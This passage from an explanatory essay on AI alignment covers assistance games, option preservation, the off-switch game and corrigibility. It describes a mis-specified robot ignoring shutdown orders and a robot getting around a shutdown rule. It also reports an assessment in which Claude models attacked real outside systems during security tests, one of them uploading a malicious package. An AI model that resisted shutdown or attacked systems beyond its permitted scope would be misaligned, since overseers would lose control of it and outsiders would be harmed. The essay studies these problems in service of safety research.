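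Cannell's more general reply to technical objections was that anything that prevents an AI system from empowering people would probably also prevent a selfish system from empowering itself. If long-range empowerment is too hard to calculate, for example, the selfish system can't calculate it either. So if the objections are right, there is also less to fear from selfish systems.

This is a fair answer to objections about computing power and approximation, but a much weaker one to the problems of changing or misidentifying the person, because a selfish system doesn't have to find anyone else in its model of the world or judge which changes they would welcome. A dangerous system also need not maximise a measure of power. It may gather power only as a means to some other goal, and use that goal to decide when to stop gathering power and start using it. An assistant that knows nothing about what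 people want has no such goal on which to base that decision.

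## Using the measures alongside knowledge of the person

Most assistants know something about what people want. A household robot may know that someone wants to eat but not which dish. It can use what it knows to decide which options to keep open and when to give them up.

### Keeping options open because of uncertainty

In an assistance game, an agent that expects to learn more about the person's goal has a reason not to close off options too soon, even without a general measure. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study the idealised case from Turner's thesis, in which the person reveals the true goal at a random time. They prove that before that happens, the agent should balance average reward against its POWER, both calculated over the reward functions the person might have.

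An agent that never expects to find out what the person wants can do no better than maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible. An agent that does expect to find out should also consider what position it will be in when that happens. Turner and colleagues compare this to an Uber driver with no passenger, who waits where they can quickly pick up a range of probable customers. The driver needs to be near likely customers, which may not be where they can reach the most streets.

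*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a similar choice in a kitchen. A woman says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake, so the robot has conflicting evidence about what she wants. It can make the flour directly into pasta, or into dough that it can then use for either cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone.

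Suppose there is enough flour for one dish. The right dish is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Each stage of cooking takes one step. The robot assigns equal probability to the woman wanting cake and wanting toast, and she will tell it which she wants after three steps.

| Robot's plan | Dish is ready after | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and bake at once | 2 steps | 4.05 |
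| Do nothing until she answers | 5 steps | 5.90 |
| Make dough, then wait | 4 steps | 6.56 |

Making dough is best because it saves time whichever of the two dishes she wants. If the robot were more than 81% sure which one she wanted, it would do better to bake that dish without waiting.

However, making dough rules out pasta. A robot that counted possible dishes would leave the flour alone, because flour can still become any of the three. With these numbers, making dough is better if the chance she wants pasta is below one in 11. The robot therefore has to know which dishes she is likely to want before it can tell which options to keep.

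Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the right choice can also depend on how the robot interprets conflicting evidence. In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. If each source could be wrong about any single dish, both favourites might be mistakes and pasta might be best, so the robot should save the flour. If the robot instead trusts the sources where they lead to the same behaviour, it can rule out pasta, which neither would have it make, and should make dough. In another test, both sources favoured cake and neither gave a clear reason to make toast or pasta. The robot should then bake a cake, and it did so with six of the seven methods the researchers tried.

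Krasheninnikov and colleagues also changed how AUP affects the robot's decisions. Subtracting the penalty from the reward counts it against the whole plan to bake, so the robot may never start. They instead apply the penalty only when the robot chooses its next action, and count only losses. The robot can then begin a plan that will eventually use up options, and stop to get more information just before the step that uses them up.

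Stopping helps only if someone can provide that information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, consider agents that avoid irreparable errors by asking for help. They prove that, in the setting they study, any algorithm that avoids such errors earns an average reward that falls short of the best policy's by an amount that shrinks towards zero over time, even in worlds where irreversible harm is possible. Caution need not make an agent much less useful in the long run, but the agent relies on its helper's knowledge to avoid the errors it can't undo.

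### When the agent stops deferring

The same reasoning gives an agent a reason to let people switch it off, since they may know that its plan is bad. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), this reason is stronger the more uncertain the agent is about what people want.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth either 10 or −10 to someone. It can act at once, or wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5. At 95%, acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5. Once the robot is more than 90% sure the action is good, it has no reason to wait, because the person's mistakes would lose more value on average than their corrections would save.

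If designers deliberately keep the robot uncertain about people's preferences, it still needs to know something about them to choose a useful action to propose. *The Off-Switch Game* reports that encouraging deference reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will accept shutdown if four conditions hold. One condition, that people never ask for shutdown when continuing would be better, does not hold for people who make mistakes.

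Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. MIRI raised it as an objection to work on assistance games by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an imaginary AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't certain what that colour is. The system has a reason to ask about colours and to put off painting the paperclips, but no reason to let anyone stop it from making them.

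An agent that has learned people's wishes correctly no longer needs to defer. In the off-switch example, the person is better off if a robot that is rightly 95% sure acts without waiting, but a robot can be just as sure when it is wrong.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage this could do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot believes that the −50 is +54. The faulty robot still doesn't know which value is the right one, but 2 and 54 are both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and ignores an instruction to shut down.

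In 5% of cases, the robot has the fault and the risky action is a disaster. These cases reduce the average result by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, nothing the person does can make the average positive. The robot's uncertainty doesn't help, because it doesn't include the possibility of an error in the reward function.

### Shifting the weight with confidence

An assistant could also give more weight to a general measure when it knows less about the person. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that when estimates of someone's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, an assistant should favour preserving or expanding the person's future options, and do so more strongly as its confidence falls. They argue that AI systems help shape what people want, so these options should include the person's ability to revise their own beliefs and preferences.

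Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for this. The simplest would multiply an action's expected result by the assistant's confidence in its best guess, multiply empowerment by the remaining doubt, and add the two. In the house with four doors, the robot is at first 70% sure that the person wants the desk. Suppose that each bit of empowerment counts as 0.5 units of reward:

- Asking, then escorting the person, scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.
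- Opening all the doors scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93.

The robot therefore opens the cellar instead of asking. It would ask only if one bit of empowerment counted for less than about 0.12. The formula doesn't set this exchange rate, and the robot still gives the cellar as much weight as the desk when it calculates empowerment.

It would be better to build what the robot knows into the measure. Heitzig and Potham require every possible goal to count equally when they add up how well a person could attain each one. A designer who drops this requirement can multiply each goal's term by its estimated probability. Suppose the robot estimates a probability of 0.6 that someone in room A wants to be in room B, 0.39 that they want to stay in A, and 0.01 that they want the lamp at some particular setting. If we ignore delay, opening the door adds 0.6 to the sum. The robot chooses this over the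 lamp, which can add at most 0.01 whether it has two settings or 1,024.

With an exponent of 1, however, the weighted sum is the chance that the person attains their goal, allowing for delay. Maximising it is then the same as ordinary help under uncertainty about the goal. The measure no longer favours useless options, but bad probability estimates will cause the same errors as in any other form of goal inference.

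The robot also needs to know how confident it should be before it gives up options. When the person has a hurt knee, asking is worth 0.95 and being carried to the right room is worth 1. If a mistake is worth w, carrying the person without asking is better when the robot's confidence exceeds

(0.95 − w)/(1 − w).

So far the robot has locked the door after carrying the person. If it left the door unlocked, the person could correct a mistake by asking it to carry them to the other room. Suppose the extra time and effort reduces the value of the outcome by 0.15, so a corrected mistake is worth 0.85.

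| Result of a mistake | Confidence needed to carry without asking |
|---|---|
| Door unlocked, worth 0.85 | 67% |
| Door locked, worth 0 | 95% |
| Door locked, worth −10 | 99.5% |

Reversibility is useful even though it doesn't show where the person wants to go. When a mistake is easy to correct, the robot can act on a weaker guess and ask less often.

Leaving the door unlocked also protects the person from an overconfident robot. Suppose the robot is 99% sure but right only 80% of the time. Carrying the person is still worth 0.97 on average if the door is unlocked, slightly more than asking, but 0.80 if it is locked, or −1.2 if being locked in the wrong room is scored as −10. The robot still has to know how much a mistake would bother this person, because an unlocked door is little help to someone who is too shy to ask for another trip.

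### Rules that hold whatever the agent believes

These methods all depend on the agent's estimates, so they can fail when those estimates are badly wrong. Designers can add rules that apply whatever the agent believes. Carey considers a robot that must shut down whenever someone tells it to. The person can recommend the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot has started the risky one. The result is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

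But the faulty robot will get around the rule if it can pursue its plan without passing through the state in which the shutdown instruction works, because it predicts that people will sometimes give the instruction by mistake. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, since a robot that works properly would then shut down too and do nothing useful. Designers could instead compensate the robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if getting around the rule leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it brings even a tiny gain, for example because the robot can use the shutdown button's parts for something else.

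Carey concludes that the rule should be in a small module that people can check thoroughly and that can override the rest of the system. The agent should have no reason to disable this module and a slight reason to keep it. The module would then work even if the agent had the wrong reward function or wrong beliefs about people.

Recent incidents show why such rules might be needed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

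A model that weighed the risk to outsiders would need to be very sure that it was in a simulation before attacking. If a successful attack is worth 1 in a simulation and −100 against a real system, the model should attack only if it is more than 99% sure. But a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attack. When Anthropic edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was more likely but still attacked.

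A simple rule would forbid the model from attacking any system that nobody has confirmed is part of the test. The model could follow this rule without estimating how likely its surroundings were to be real or what the owners of other systems wanted. Testers can also cut off internet access, which works even if the model ignores its instructions. In these incidents the models had internet access, so outsiders depended on the models' restraint. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

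Someone who writes a rule against hacking already knows that people don't want strangers breaking into their computers. A designer could forbid every effect outside the task's own files without knowing this, but that rule would also stop an agent from sending an email its user had asked for. To allow the email and forbid hacking, the designer has to judge which effects people would accept.
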